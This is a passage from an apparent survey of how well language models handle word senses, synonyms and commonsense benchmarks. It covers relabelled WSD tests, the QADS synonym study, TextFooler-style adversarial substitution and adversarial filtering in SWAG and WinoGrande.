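Meconi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose chat model, the definitions and three solved examples. It scored 83.2 on the corrected standard test, almost the same as the 83.0 scored by ConSeC, a specialised successor to ESCHER, but the two systems made errors on different items. GPT-4o scored 45.6 on hardEN, where most of the specialised systems scored 0, while ConSeC did better on the easier items. GPT-4o also scored 76.8 on 42D. On more than 5,500 newly labelled words from news texts it scored 84.3, so it had not simply memorised the public answers.

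On 400 randomly chosen items, a human expert scored 91.25% and GPT-4o scored 82.5%, a difference of 35 items. The human score comes from one specialist, so it is a weak guide to how most adults would do. Some of GPT-4o's errors were serious. When a stranger "started to cross the street", it took "started" to mean jumped in surprise. Other errors were slight, and Navigli estimates that GPT-4o would nearly match the expert if it stopped making the serious ones.

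### Correcting the answer key again

Philippov and colleagues suspected that wrong labels were still lowering the best models' scores. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 on the 4,917 items of the corrected standard test and selected the 363 where at least six disagreed with the label. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed these items independently, without knowing the existing label or which sense any model had chosen. A sense became the label if at least two of them chose it. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, mostly because no two reviewers chose the same sense or because at least two found that none could be chosen. The resulting test, lexEN, has 4,861 items.

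Some of the old labels were wrong. In a sentence about companies bidding for "auctioned fields", the answer key labeled "fields" as enclosed farmland, but the text was about oil. One removed item was a wish that political leaders would be "mute", for which WordNet's only sense was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness.

The researchers scored the same answers against all three versions of the key:

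| System | Original labels | Maru and colleagues' labels | lexEN labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Always the most frequent sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent on the same 4,861 items. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the 6% of items that Claude Fable 5's safety filter declined.*

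GPT-5.5 scores nearly eleven points higher than ConSeC when graded against the corrected labels, though its lead appears to be less than four points with the original ones. The differences between the top three models are too small to be statistically reliable.

GPT-5.5 selected the items for review, so a label could change only where GPT-5.5 already disagreed with it. This must favour GPT-5.5 to some extent, and probably other models that learned from similar text. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, still gained 3.3 points from the last round of corrections, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. Few errors seem to remain among the unreviewed items, since five other model families unanimously disputed only 0.35% of those labels. Because that figure comes from models, only a human review of a random sample could confirm it.

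Labels also turned out to be part of the reason why the older systems had stalled. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all of SemCor, which changed 21% of the labels, and retrained three older systems without altering anything else:

| System | Original test labels, before → after | Maru and colleagues' labels, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 → 81.1 | 77.2 → 83.3 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 → 82.4 | 79.3 → 84.8 |
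| ConSeC | 81.6 → 84.1 | 82.3 → 87.6 |

People labelled both tests before GPT-5.5 existed, so the older systems' gains don't merely reflect agreement with GPT-5.5. The three systems improved by 12 to 18 points on items where the right sense is not the first one WordNet lists, and became slightly worse on the others. Training on SemCor's original labels seems to have made the systems choose the first sense too often. The experiment shows that the new labels were better for training overall, not that every changed label had been wrong.

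### How finely people can divide meanings

Even with a corrected key, some items have no clear answer. To measure how far the three lexicographers agreed, Philippov and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar{P}-\bar{P}_e}{1-\bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the share of reviewer pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share expected if reviewers chose senses at random, with each sense as likely as it was in their actual choices overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the 363 reviewed items, pairs of lexicographers agreed about 54% of the time. Chance agreement was below 2% because the items involve so many different words and senses, and kappa was 0.537. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the items.

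These were the most disputed items in the test, so agreement on ordinary ones is presumably much higher. The disagreements were also often trivial. In a sentence reporting "no evidence the jury was driven by passion", two lexicographers took "evidence" to mean grounds for believing something, while the third chose the legal sense because the context was a court ruling. Both readings are sensible, and a reader who never considered the difference would still understand the sentence.

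In *CSI*, Lacerra, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2020) had already blamed fine distinctions between senses for the low scores of earlier systems and proposed a coarser list of senses. Philippov and colleagues tested the idea by merging close senses, as grouped in their own dictionary for language learners, and rescoring the same answers. Agreement between the lexicographers rose to a kappa of 0.740. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 66% to 87% on the 307 disputed items that stayed in the test, and reached 98.7% on the whole test.

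Merging senses can never lower a score, so some improvement was certain. To measure this effect, the researchers also merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes. Random merging raised the models' scores on the disputed items by 9 to 10 points, about half as much as the real groupings did. Three public groupings, which the researchers had not designed, gave smaller but still large gains, with average scores of 78% to 81%.

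The leading models agreed with the lexicographers slightly less than the lexicographers agreed with one another when word senses were finely divided, with no detectable difference when the senses were coarse. But the models agreed with each other far more than with any person, which suggests that they share some errors. For instance, all three lexicographers took "negotiation" in "negotiation text" to mean the activity of negotiating, while all three models took it to mean a discussion, which is hard to see as a failure of common sense.

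GPT-5.5 was wrong on 14.6% of the items when scored against the original labels. Correcting the answer key removes 10.2 percentage points of that error, and merging close senses removes another 3.1, leaving 1.3. Some of the reduction from merging would occur whichever senses were merged. The same steps reduce ConSeC's error from 18.2% to 6.1%, so a much larger share of its errors was real.

### Same meaning or not?

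In the word-in-context task, a model sees two sentences that contain the same word and has to decide whether the word means the same in both. The task was meant to avoid the need for lists of senses. In early results, GPT-3 scored close to chance, while Navigli puts human accuracy at about 80%.

*WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences measures something different from word sense disambiguation. For example, "club" might refer to a sports club in one sentence and a decision-making body in the other. Both are organised groups of people, so a person may well answer "same", while a model may notice the difference and answer "different". Without a list of senses, it is unclear how much the meanings must differ for "different" to be the correct answer.

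To test this explanation, they gave six open models the same pairs of sentences with and without the possible senses. The models also did ordinary disambiguation with the same coarse senses. These are the average scores:

| Task | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different, coarse senses, no list | 74.9 | 78.5 |
| Same or different, coarse senses, list supplied | 81.0 | 84.9 |
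| Same or different, fine senses, no list | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| Same or different, fine senses, list supplied | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| Choosing a coarse sense from a list | 86.3 | 92.7 |

The list helped in every comparison. Asking for written reasoning helped with coarse senses but not with fine ones, perhaps because explaining an answer leads a model to list more differences. People who examined the models' errors found that many involved unclear labels or a different boundary between senses.

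Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a list of definitions also tells the model something about the word, so the improvement doesn't come purely from knowing how fine the distinctions should be. But arithmetic supports their view. If a model identifies a sense correctly 92.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both sentences of a pair right about 86% of the time. The score with a list and written reasoning was 84.9, so comparing the two meanings seems to have added little difficulty once the model had the list. A low word-in-context score is therefore poor evidence that a model misunderstands either sentence.

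### Small models, rare senses and unprompted use

Some failures remain after these corrections, most clearly in small general-purpose models. On lexEN, always choosing a word's most frequent sense scores 61.6, while Phi 4 Mini scored 64.0 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.8. The smallest model Meconi and colleagues tested, with one billion parameters, also depended heavily on the order of the options and favoured the early ones.

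Small models can still learn this task. In *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026) fine-tuned models with up to about four billion parameters on examples that explain why a sense fits. On a test with many uncommon senses, the best of these models did about as well as GPT-4-Turbo did without such training. Philippov and colleagues trained a specialised system with only 298 million parameters on the relabelled SemCor, and it scored 87.4 on Maru and colleagues' version of the test, four points more than GPT-4o.

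Rare senses are a more persistent worry. Navigli concludes that language models still tend to default to the common meaning of a word, citing GPT-4o's results on 42D and hardEN as part of the evidence. Newer models have improved a great deal. The most frequent sense is wrong for 38.4% of the items in lexEN, and GPT-5.5 missed only 4.4% of all items. Even if all its errors were on less frequent senses, it got at least 88% of those items right. It also wasn't relying on the order of the options, since shuffling them lowered the scores of five leading configurations by an average of 0.23 points. But a less frequent sense isn't necessarily rare, so 42D would be a harder test for these models.

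All of these tests also identify the word in question, and most list its possible meanings. Picking from such a list is easier than using the right sense unprompted, so Philippov and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit. In *Inspicio*, Ciletti (2026) had models find WordNet senses for Latin and Greek verbs without a list. The best version of the system included the right sense among its top 50 candidates 96% of the time, a much looser standard than choosing it.

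Choosing from a fixed list of meanings can also make the task harder. When Meconi and colleagues let models explain a word's meaning freely, human judges accepted up to 98% of the explanations, probably because an explanation doesn't have to match one of the senses WordNet lists. The request still drew the models' attention to the word, however.

Translation comes closer to ordinary use, because nothing warns the model that a word is ambiguous. Navigli reports results from DiBiMT, a test of sentences with ambiguous words, for which people have listed good and bad translations. GPT-4 translated the ambiguous word acceptably about 70% of the time on average, and about 60% of the time in some languages. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may do much better, but a score of 95% when they are given the possible senses does not establish that they do.

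## Replacing words with synonyms in reading tests

A reading test can show whether a model uses the right meaning of a word when nothing draws attention to the word. When Lin and colleagues replaced words in such a test with synonyms, ELECTRA's accuracy fell from 88% to 22%, and they concluded that even leading models handled synonyms poorly. Later studies with better controls found much smaller drops, and several features of the original results suggest that synonyms were not the main problem.

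### The original test

Lin and colleagues started from SQuAD 2.0, a test that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018). Each item pairs a Wikipedia paragraph with a question. A system has to mark the words in the paragraph that answer the question, known as the answer span, or reply that the paragraph contains no answer. Paid workers wrote 53,775 unanswerable questions, each of which had to have a tempting wrong answer in the paragraph. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A system asked for the treaty's name might mark the Act, although the paragraph never names the treaty.

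SQuAD has two standard scores. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer, apart from minor differences such as punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "four years" and a system answers "every four years", exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.8, because two of the system's three words are in the reference answer and no reference word is missing. On unanswerable questions, both scores are 1 for declining to answer and 0 for giving any answer.

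In the development set, which researchers use to test their systems, 5,945 of the 11,873 questions have no answer, so a program that always declines to answer scores 50%. The majority response of about five people per question scored 86.3% on exact match. Clark, Luong and colleagues reported in *ELECTRA* (2020) that ELECTRA-large, the largest of the model's three versions, scored 88.0%.

### Building the synonym questions

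Lin and colleagues made their altered version, QADS, by replacing words in the questions on the 35 articles in the development set. They left the paragraphs unchanged. One paragraph describes the parliament of the Australian state of Victoria, and the question is "What is the term of office for each house member?" WordNet lists fourteen meanings of "house", including a dwelling and a law-making assembly. Replacing "house" with "chamber" would keep the question's meaning, but replacing it with "home" would make the question nonsensical.

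The researchers chose each word's meaning automatically with an enhanced version of Lesk's method, which was right only 48.7% of the time. Using the whole paragraph as context added 3 points. A rival method scored between 39% and 54%, depending on the subject.

Because about half of the automatically chosen synonyms were wrong, the researchers hired university-educated native English speakers to check them. These workers could also add their own synonyms, and they marked names, idioms and fixed phrases such as "according to", where replacing a single word doesn't work. The resulting set had just over 5,000 questions, some with one word replaced and others with every suitable word replaced.

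The checking was probably good enough to remove most of the bad synonyms, though not all. Each worker had a separate block of at least 2,000 questions and received payment only if at least 90% of the checks were properly done. The researchers re-examined 15% to 20% of the work. If a tenth of the questions still contained a bad synonym, that would explain only a small part of the drop in these results:

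| Training and test | ELECTRA-small | ELECTRA-base | ELECTRA-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, tested on SQuAD 2.0 | 70.1 | 83.27 | 87.85 |
| Fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, tested on QADS | 20.3 | 22.15 | 22.25 |
| Fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 and 80% of QADS, tested on the rest of QADS | 21.32 | 25.64 | 25.93 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

The large model scored 26% on QADS after fine-tuning on that dataset, which is the figure given in the paper's abstract. Without fine-tuning, it scored 22.25%.

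### Why synonyms probably don't explain the drop

Lin and colleagues did not report how ELECTRA scored on the same 5,000 questions before they replaced any words. The 87.85% is for SQuAD 2.0 as a whole, and questions with replaceable words might be harder than average. But this can't account for much of the drop. ELECTRA-large missed about 1,440 of the 11,873 questions in the development set. Even if all of them had ended up in QADS, it would still have answered about 71% of the original versions correctly. (This assumes that QADS contains each question only once. Several versions of the same hard questions could push the figure lower.)

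The SQuAD 2.0 scores in the table also seem to mix two measures, exact match and F1. For ELECTRA-base, Clark and colleagues reported an exact match of 80.5 and an F1 of 83.3, so the table's 83.27 looks like F1. For ELECTRA-large, they reported 88.0 and 90.6, so 87.85 looks like exact match. This changes the size of the drop by only a few points, but it leaves unclear which measure the QADS scores use.

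Lin and colleagues wrote that people see little difference between the two sets of questions, but they reported no test of how well people answer the new ones. They also gave no analysis of the errors, which would have shown whether ELECTRA marked the wrong words or declined to answer.

ELECTRA may well have declined to answer too often. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 unanswerable questions and found that half depended on a negation, an antonym, or a changed name, number or date. A model fine-tuned on such questions might learn that an unexpected word means the paragraph has no answer. ELECTRA was pretrained to spot substituted words, which could have strengthened this tendency. If so, the model might recognise that "way" and "direction" are similar but still treat the change as a sign that the question is unanswerable.

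The three models scored 20.3%, 22.15% and 22.25% on QADS, although they differ by almost 18 points on SQuAD 2.0. Their QADS scores would be this similar if all three had declined nearly every question, because each would then have scored about the percentage of questions that have no answer. Lin and colleagues did not report that percentage. If it is about half, as in the development set, a model that always declined would score more than twice as high as any of the three did.

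Fine-tuning on about 4,000 QADS questions raised the scores by only 1 to 4 points, which is even harder to explain. The training should have taught the models to stop declining to answer so often. Its questions covered the same 35 articles as the test questions, and may even have included other versions of them. One possibility is an error in matching the altered questions to their answers, which would lower all three models' scores and make fine-tuning nearly useless. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but it would fit the figures better than ignorance of synonyms does.

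An earlier study by some of the same researchers adds to the doubt. *Testing QA Systems' ability in Processing Synonym Commonsense Knowledge* (Sigdel, Lin and colleagues, 2020) replaced nouns in SQuAD 2.0 questions with synonyms to produce 11,000 new questions. BERT-base's accuracy fell about 12 points, from 74.98% to 63.24%, compared with 66 points for ELECTRA-large.

Lin and colleagues cited the BERT result as 63.6% and took it as a sign that BERT handles synonyms much better than ELECTRA. They said about 20% of BERT's correct answers were "lucky hits" but did not define the term. Removing a fifth of the correct answers would still leave BERT at 51%, more than double ELECTRA's score. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is imperfect. ELECTRA-large scores much higher than BERT on the original test, so a difference in the questions or the scoring seems a more likely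 explanation for the gap than such a large difference in vocabulary.

Better error analyses of similar models also point to other weaknesses. In *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT*, Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci sorted the errors that three models made when answering a series of questions about a passage. RoBERTa had an F1 of 81.2 overall but only 40.1 when the answer was a number from one to five, which usually required counting. It scored 72.9 when the answer was part of a negated phrase and 82.3 when the relevant text contained an antonym of a word in the question. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci did not test synonyms separately but suspected that word meaning was BERT's greatest strength.

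The evidence from 2020 therefore supports a moderate drop for BERT. ELECTRA's 22% is a poor measure of what it knew about synonyms.

### Smaller drops in newer models

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared each model's scores on the same items before and after rewriting, for 23 models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from SQuAD and all of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions on academic subjects. The language model Llama 3.3 70B made two new versions of each item, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that changed the syntax but kept the words, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

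On SQuAD, synonyms lowered exact match by 2.1 to 5.8 points for 22 of the 23 models. The exception was the smallest, which lost 0.9 points from an original score of only 20.8. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, compared with 1.64 for changes of syntax. These are some of the results:

| Model | SQuAD, original | Lost with synonyms | Lost with new syntax | MMLU, original | Lost with synonyms | Lost with new syntax |
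|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 84.9 | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 80.4 | 9.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 80.0 | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 71.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 85.5 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

*Exact match for SQuAD and accuracy for MMLU, in per cent. Losses are in percentage points.*

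The SQuAD results don't directly refute Lin and colleagues, because the tests differ in several ways. Lin and colleagues changed only the question, which could remove a word it shared with the paragraph. Kostić and colleagues also rewrote the paragraph, leaving only the answer unchanged. If "direction" became "way" in both places, a model could still match the question to the paragraph without knowing that the words are synonyms. Kostić and colleagues also used the older version of SQuAD, in which every question has an answer, so there was less risk of models declining to answer too often. Their models answered from a prompt, without fine-tuning on SQuAD.

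Some of the answers that no longer match exactly may not be wrong, since an answer with even one extra word gets no credit. The average exact-match score fell by 4.2 points, while the average score for similarity in meaning to the reference answer fell by 1.8. The two scores use different scales, so comparing these drops doesn't show exactly how many answers were still acceptable.

### When a synonym damages the question

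MMLU shows a much larger effect, but some of it comes from damaged questions. One question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's view that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Maslow's theory, but in the rewritten question it becomes "Ladder of necessities". The other options change too. "Expectancy-value", the name of another psychological theory, becomes "Anticipation-benefit".

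A psychology student might still guess the right answer, because a ladder is a kind of hierarchy. But the question now also tests whether the student can work out which theories the invented names refer to. Here the rewriting model failed to follow its instruction to preserve specialist terms.

About 16% of all items would have to be damaged to explain Qwen3 235B's overall loss of 9.4 points, assuming that the model must guess among four options on damaged items and that the other items are unaffected. It scored 85.5% on the original items, so guessing would lower its score on the damaged ones by about 60 points. Nobody has measured the real percentage, and many damaged items would probably remain partly answerable.

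A figure of 16% is still plausible, however. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) tested a program that makes small changes to text that are meant to preserve its meaning. A language model used as a judge rated 74% of the word-level changes as preserving the meaning. These changes included typing errors and dropped words as well as synonyms, so the result is only a rough guide to how often synonyms change the meaning.

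Kostić and colleagues concluded that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language. That could explain why MMLU scores fell by 7.72 points with synonyms but only 1.64 with changed syntax. But replacing words can also destroy names like "Hierarchy of needs", which changing the syntax leaves intact. On SQuAD, where the answer stayed intact in the paragraph, the effects were closer, with average F1 losses of 3.38 points for synonyms and 2.72 for syntax. This suggests that damaged terms contributed to the larger gap on MMLU, although the tests also differ in other ways, such as MMLU requiring a model to recall the answer rather than find it in a paragraph.

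Damage to the questions could also help explain why larger models' scores fell more on MMLU. The correlation between a model's size (on a logarithmic scale) and its drop in score was 0.84. If a model already scores near the 25% expected from guessing, as Llama 3.2 1B does, its score can't fall much further when a question becomes unclear. On SQuAD, where even that model scored well above zero, larger models' scores tended to fall slightly less, with a correlation of −0.47.

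The models' ranking changed little. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.98 between the original and synonym versions of MMLU and 0.93 for SQuAD. A test can therefore overstate how well models handle varied wording and still be useful for comparing them.

### Searching for the most harmful synonym

Kostić and colleagues made one synonym version of each item without looking for words that would cause errors. In other studies, researchers search for such words, which produces much larger effects.

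A well-known early example is TextFooler, a program that Jin, Jin and colleagues presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). It deletes each word of a text in turn and records how much the model's confidence in the correct answer changes. Then it starts with the most influential word and tries up to 50 similar words in its place, keeping only those that pass automatic checks of grammar and meaning. If a replacement makes the model answer incorrectly, the search ends. Otherwise, the program keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. For movie reviews of about 20 words, it queried BERT an average of 166 times per review.

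To measure how much the choice of words mattered, Jin and colleagues also replaced the same proportion of words at randomly chosen positions:

| Task | BERT, original text | Random positions | Most influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a movie review positive or negative? | 86.0 | 68.3 | 11.5 |
| What is a news item about? | 94.2 | 80.8 | 12.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 89.4 | 59.2 | 4.0 |

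*Accuracy in per cent.*

Even the middle column overstates the effect of random synonyms, because only the positions were random. The program still searched for a harmful replacement at each one. The 11.5% for movie reviews means that the program could find replacements that fooled BERT for most reviews, not that BERT would misjudge most reviews containing a few unusual synonyms.

A search for synonyms that cause errors also tends to find bad synonyms, because a word that changes the meaning is more likely to change the model's answer. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a man "shows" ransom money to another, and the program replaced "shows" with "testify". In another, replacing "kid" with "girl" changes the correct answer, because a text about a kid doesn't establish that the kid is a girl.

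People disagree about how common such errors are, partly because researchers ask raters different questions. Jin and colleagues had people compare whole sentences, and the altered movie reviews scored an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) highlighted the replaced word and asked whether the change preserved the meaning of the surrounding text. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

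Most attacks replace several words, and one bad replacement is enough to spoil the text. If $q$ is the share of replacements that preserve the meaning and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks with $i$ replacements, the share of attacks in which every replacement is acceptable is roughly

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

With $q=0.24$, an attack with one replacement has a 24% chance of being acceptable, and an attack with three has about a 1.4% chance. Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 1% and 4% of successful attacks preserved the meaning across the four programs they studied, with TextFooler at about 4%. The formula treats the replacements as independent, which they aren't. Hauser and colleagues also used a version of TextFooler that accepts less similar words than the original paper describes, which probably makes its replacements look worse.

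One of the other programs takes its synonyms from WordNet, as Lin and colleagues did. It fooled BERT on 65% of the news items it attacked. Its success rate fell to 16% when Hauser and colleagues required each new word to be at least moderately similar to the old one, by an automatic measure, so much of its success had depended on poor synonyms.

Some of BERT's errors were still real mistakes, though. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label altered movie reviews, they gave 92% of them the same label as the originals, although these reviews came from an attack on an older kind of network, not BERT. A review can lose some of its exact meaning and still be clearly negative. A model that then calls it positive is wrong, but the error isn't good evidence that the model doesn't know a synonym.

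### Worst-case rates in recent models

Recent searches rewrite whole questions instead of replacing single words with synonyms. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to rewrite factual questions. They rewarded it when a judge model accepted the new question as equivalent to the original and another model, Qwen2.5 3B, answered it incorrectly. They tested several models, each only on rewrites of questions it had originally answered correctly.

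The study reports how often one rewritten version caused an error and how often at least one of five did. If each version causes an error with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the second figure should be

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

The last column of this table gives that prediction for a set of questions called SimpleQuestions:

| Model | Error on one version | Error on at least one of five | Prediction if errors were independent |
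|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 | 86.7 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8 | 71.1 | 88.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5 | 9.9 | 26.0 | 40.7 |

*Per cent of the questions that each model originally answered correctly.*

GPT-5's error rate with five attempts is more than two and a half times its rate with one. The increase is smaller than predicted because errors are concentrated on certain questions. This is especially clear for DeepSeek-V3, which seems to get some questions wrong in almost any wording and others right in nearly all of them.

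The rewriting model had learned to cause errors, so even the rates for one version are higher than ordinary rewording would produce. Each model was also tested only on questions it had first got right, so its score could fall when a lucky guess wasn't repeated but couldn't rise. A language model judged both the rewritten questions and the answers, so some of the counted errors may be the judge's. The questions test encyclopedic facts, so the rates don't apply directly to common sense.

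In a separate test in the same study, the model's score depended heavily on the scoring rule. Qwen3 8B answered up to eight rewritten versions of each question, this time including questions it had originally got wrong. It answered 21.2% of the individual versions correctly. It got every version right for 6.1% of the questions, and at least one version right for 38.3%.

Models also change their answers when questions are reworded in ways that weren't chosen to cause errors. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five new versions of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Across all six versions, 34 models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions on average, depending on the benchmark. This share grew with the number of versions compared.

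A model can be consistent without being accurate. Several of the weakest models in that study had almost identical scores close to 25%, which suggests that they chose the same option every time. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Tran describes a test in which a program replaced words with others that people commonly confuse. Each model's average accuracy hardly changed, but around fifty of its answers did, some becoming wrong and others becoming right. The drops of 2 to 6 points that Kostić and colleagues found on SQuAD are also differences between averages, so the models probably went from right to wrong on more questions than those drops suggest.

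## Multiple-choice benchmarks and what high scores on them show

Most claims about how much common sense language models have rest on average scores from a handful of multiple-choice benchmarks. Researchers made the best-known ones between 2011 and 2020, using questions that people found easy and models of the time often got wrong. Models have since closed most of the gap with people. It is hard to tell from the scores how much everyday knowledge the models gained, because the scores also depend on how researchers chose the questions.

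### The questions

Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the oldest of these benchmarks, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2011. In each of its 273 items, the task is to decide which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the pronoun refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", it refers to the suitcase. The sentences come in pairs like this, known as twins, and experts wrote them so that knowing which words often occur together would not help.

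Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) applied this design on a much larger scale in *WINOGRANDE*. They paid online workers to write roughly 77,000 questions, and the final version has a blank in place of the pronoun. In one item, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the task is to say who has less time to get ready for school.

SWAG and HellaSwag test whether a model can pick what happens next. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) uses pairs of consecutive captions from videos and films. In one item, a woman on stage sits down at a piano. The right ending is that she nervously puts her fingers on the keys, while in a wrong one she sits on a bench as her sister plays with a doll. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) keeps this format but adds longer passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. One of its video items describes a woman with a bucket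 and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. In a wrong one, she uses a hose to keep the dog from getting soapy.

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2019) built CommonsenseQA by giving workers a concept from ConceptNet, such as "river", and three others that ConceptNet links to it in the same way, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The workers wrote three questions, one for each of these three answers. For example, the answer to "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" is "bridge". Each question also had two more wrong options, here "stream" and "bottom", for a total of five options.

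Physical IQA, or PIQA, is about household tasks and the uses of objects. Each question has two possible solutions, and *POSQA* (2023), a later test of knowledge about object sizes, puts the number of training questions at more than 16,000. An invented item in this style would ask how to get a tight ring off a finger, with soapy water and dry flour as the options. Social IQa covers people's feelings, motives and reactions, and has three options. For example, if Dana lends Sam her only umbrella in a storm, will Sam feel grateful, insulted or bored? (This item is also invented.)

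Early models were far behind people on most of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Early model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 50 | 52.8 | 92.1 to 96.5 |
| SWAG | 25 | under 60 | 88 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 47.3 (BERT-large) | 95.6 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 79.1 (RoBERTa) | 94.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 55.9 (BERT-large) | 88.9 |

*Accuracy in per cent. The early Winograd score is from 2016, and the others are the best scores when each benchmark came out.*

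Within a few months of SWAG's release, BERT scored 86.7% on it. In 2019, RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the Winograd schemas after fine-tuning on WinoGrande. That same year, Zellers and colleagues extrapolated that reaching human-level performance on HellaSwag would take more than 100,000 years of computing on one graphics processor, unless algorithms or hardware improved. But Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, scored 92% when Chizhov, Nee and colleagues tested it for *What the HellaSwag?* (2025). GPT-4 had reached 87.5% on WinoGrande by 2023, according to *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025). Both models are well behind the best ones of 2026, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

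### Adversarial filtering

When people write the wrong answers for a multiple-choice question, they tend to leave patterns, called artifacts, that give away the right one, such as a difference in length or tone. Adversarial filtering is meant to reduce artifacts by removing questions that a model can solve too easily.

For SWAG, a language model wrote 1,023 different wrong endings for each item. The filter started with a small selection of them and repeated these steps:

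1. Split the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the training items to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In each test item, find the wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one. Replace up to two of them with unused endings that it rates higher.
4. Make a new split, train a new classifier, and continue until accuracy stops falling.

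Suppose an item begins "A man opens an umbrella on a windy beach. He". The classifier gives each ending a score for how real it looks (all invented here):

| Ending | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| grips the handle with both hands | 0.60 | right answer | right answer |
| sits down inside the handle | 0.65 | wrong answer | wrong answer |
| folds the wind into his bag | 0.35 | wrong answer | removed |
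| is beach the umbrella | 0.10 | wrong answer | removed |
| pours the umbrella into a glass | 0.72 | unused | wrong answer |
| butters the sand with a towel | 0.68 | unused | wrong answer |

All three wrong endings now score higher than the right one, so the classifier gets the item wrong, though a person would still find it easy. If the next classifier learns to recognise endings like these, the filter will replace them too.

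In SWAG, this process lowered the classifiers' accuracy from about 60% to close to chance. Paid workers then checked the items and removed wrong endings that were gibberish or that they preferred to the real one.

Zellers and colleagues also defined the goal mathematically. If $\theta_i^{*}$ stands for a classifier's parameters after training on every item except item $i$, and $L$ measures its error on that item, the filter tries to make the average error as large as possible:

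$$I(\mathcal{D},f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_{\theta_i^{*}},(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $N$ is the number of items, $x_i$ is an item, and $y_i$ is its answer. The quantity depends on $f$, the type of classifier, so a dataset can be adversarial for one type and easy for another.

WinoGrande's filter, AFLite, removes whole items instead of replacing wrong answers. Sakaguchi and colleagues started with the 53,000 questions that had passed a check by other workers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of these, set those aside, and used the model to convert each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Then they trained 64 simple classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen embeddings, and had each one predict the answers to the items it had not seen. An item's score is the share of these predictions that were right:

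$$\text{score}(e)=\frac{\text{correct predictions for } e}{\text{all predictions for } e}$$

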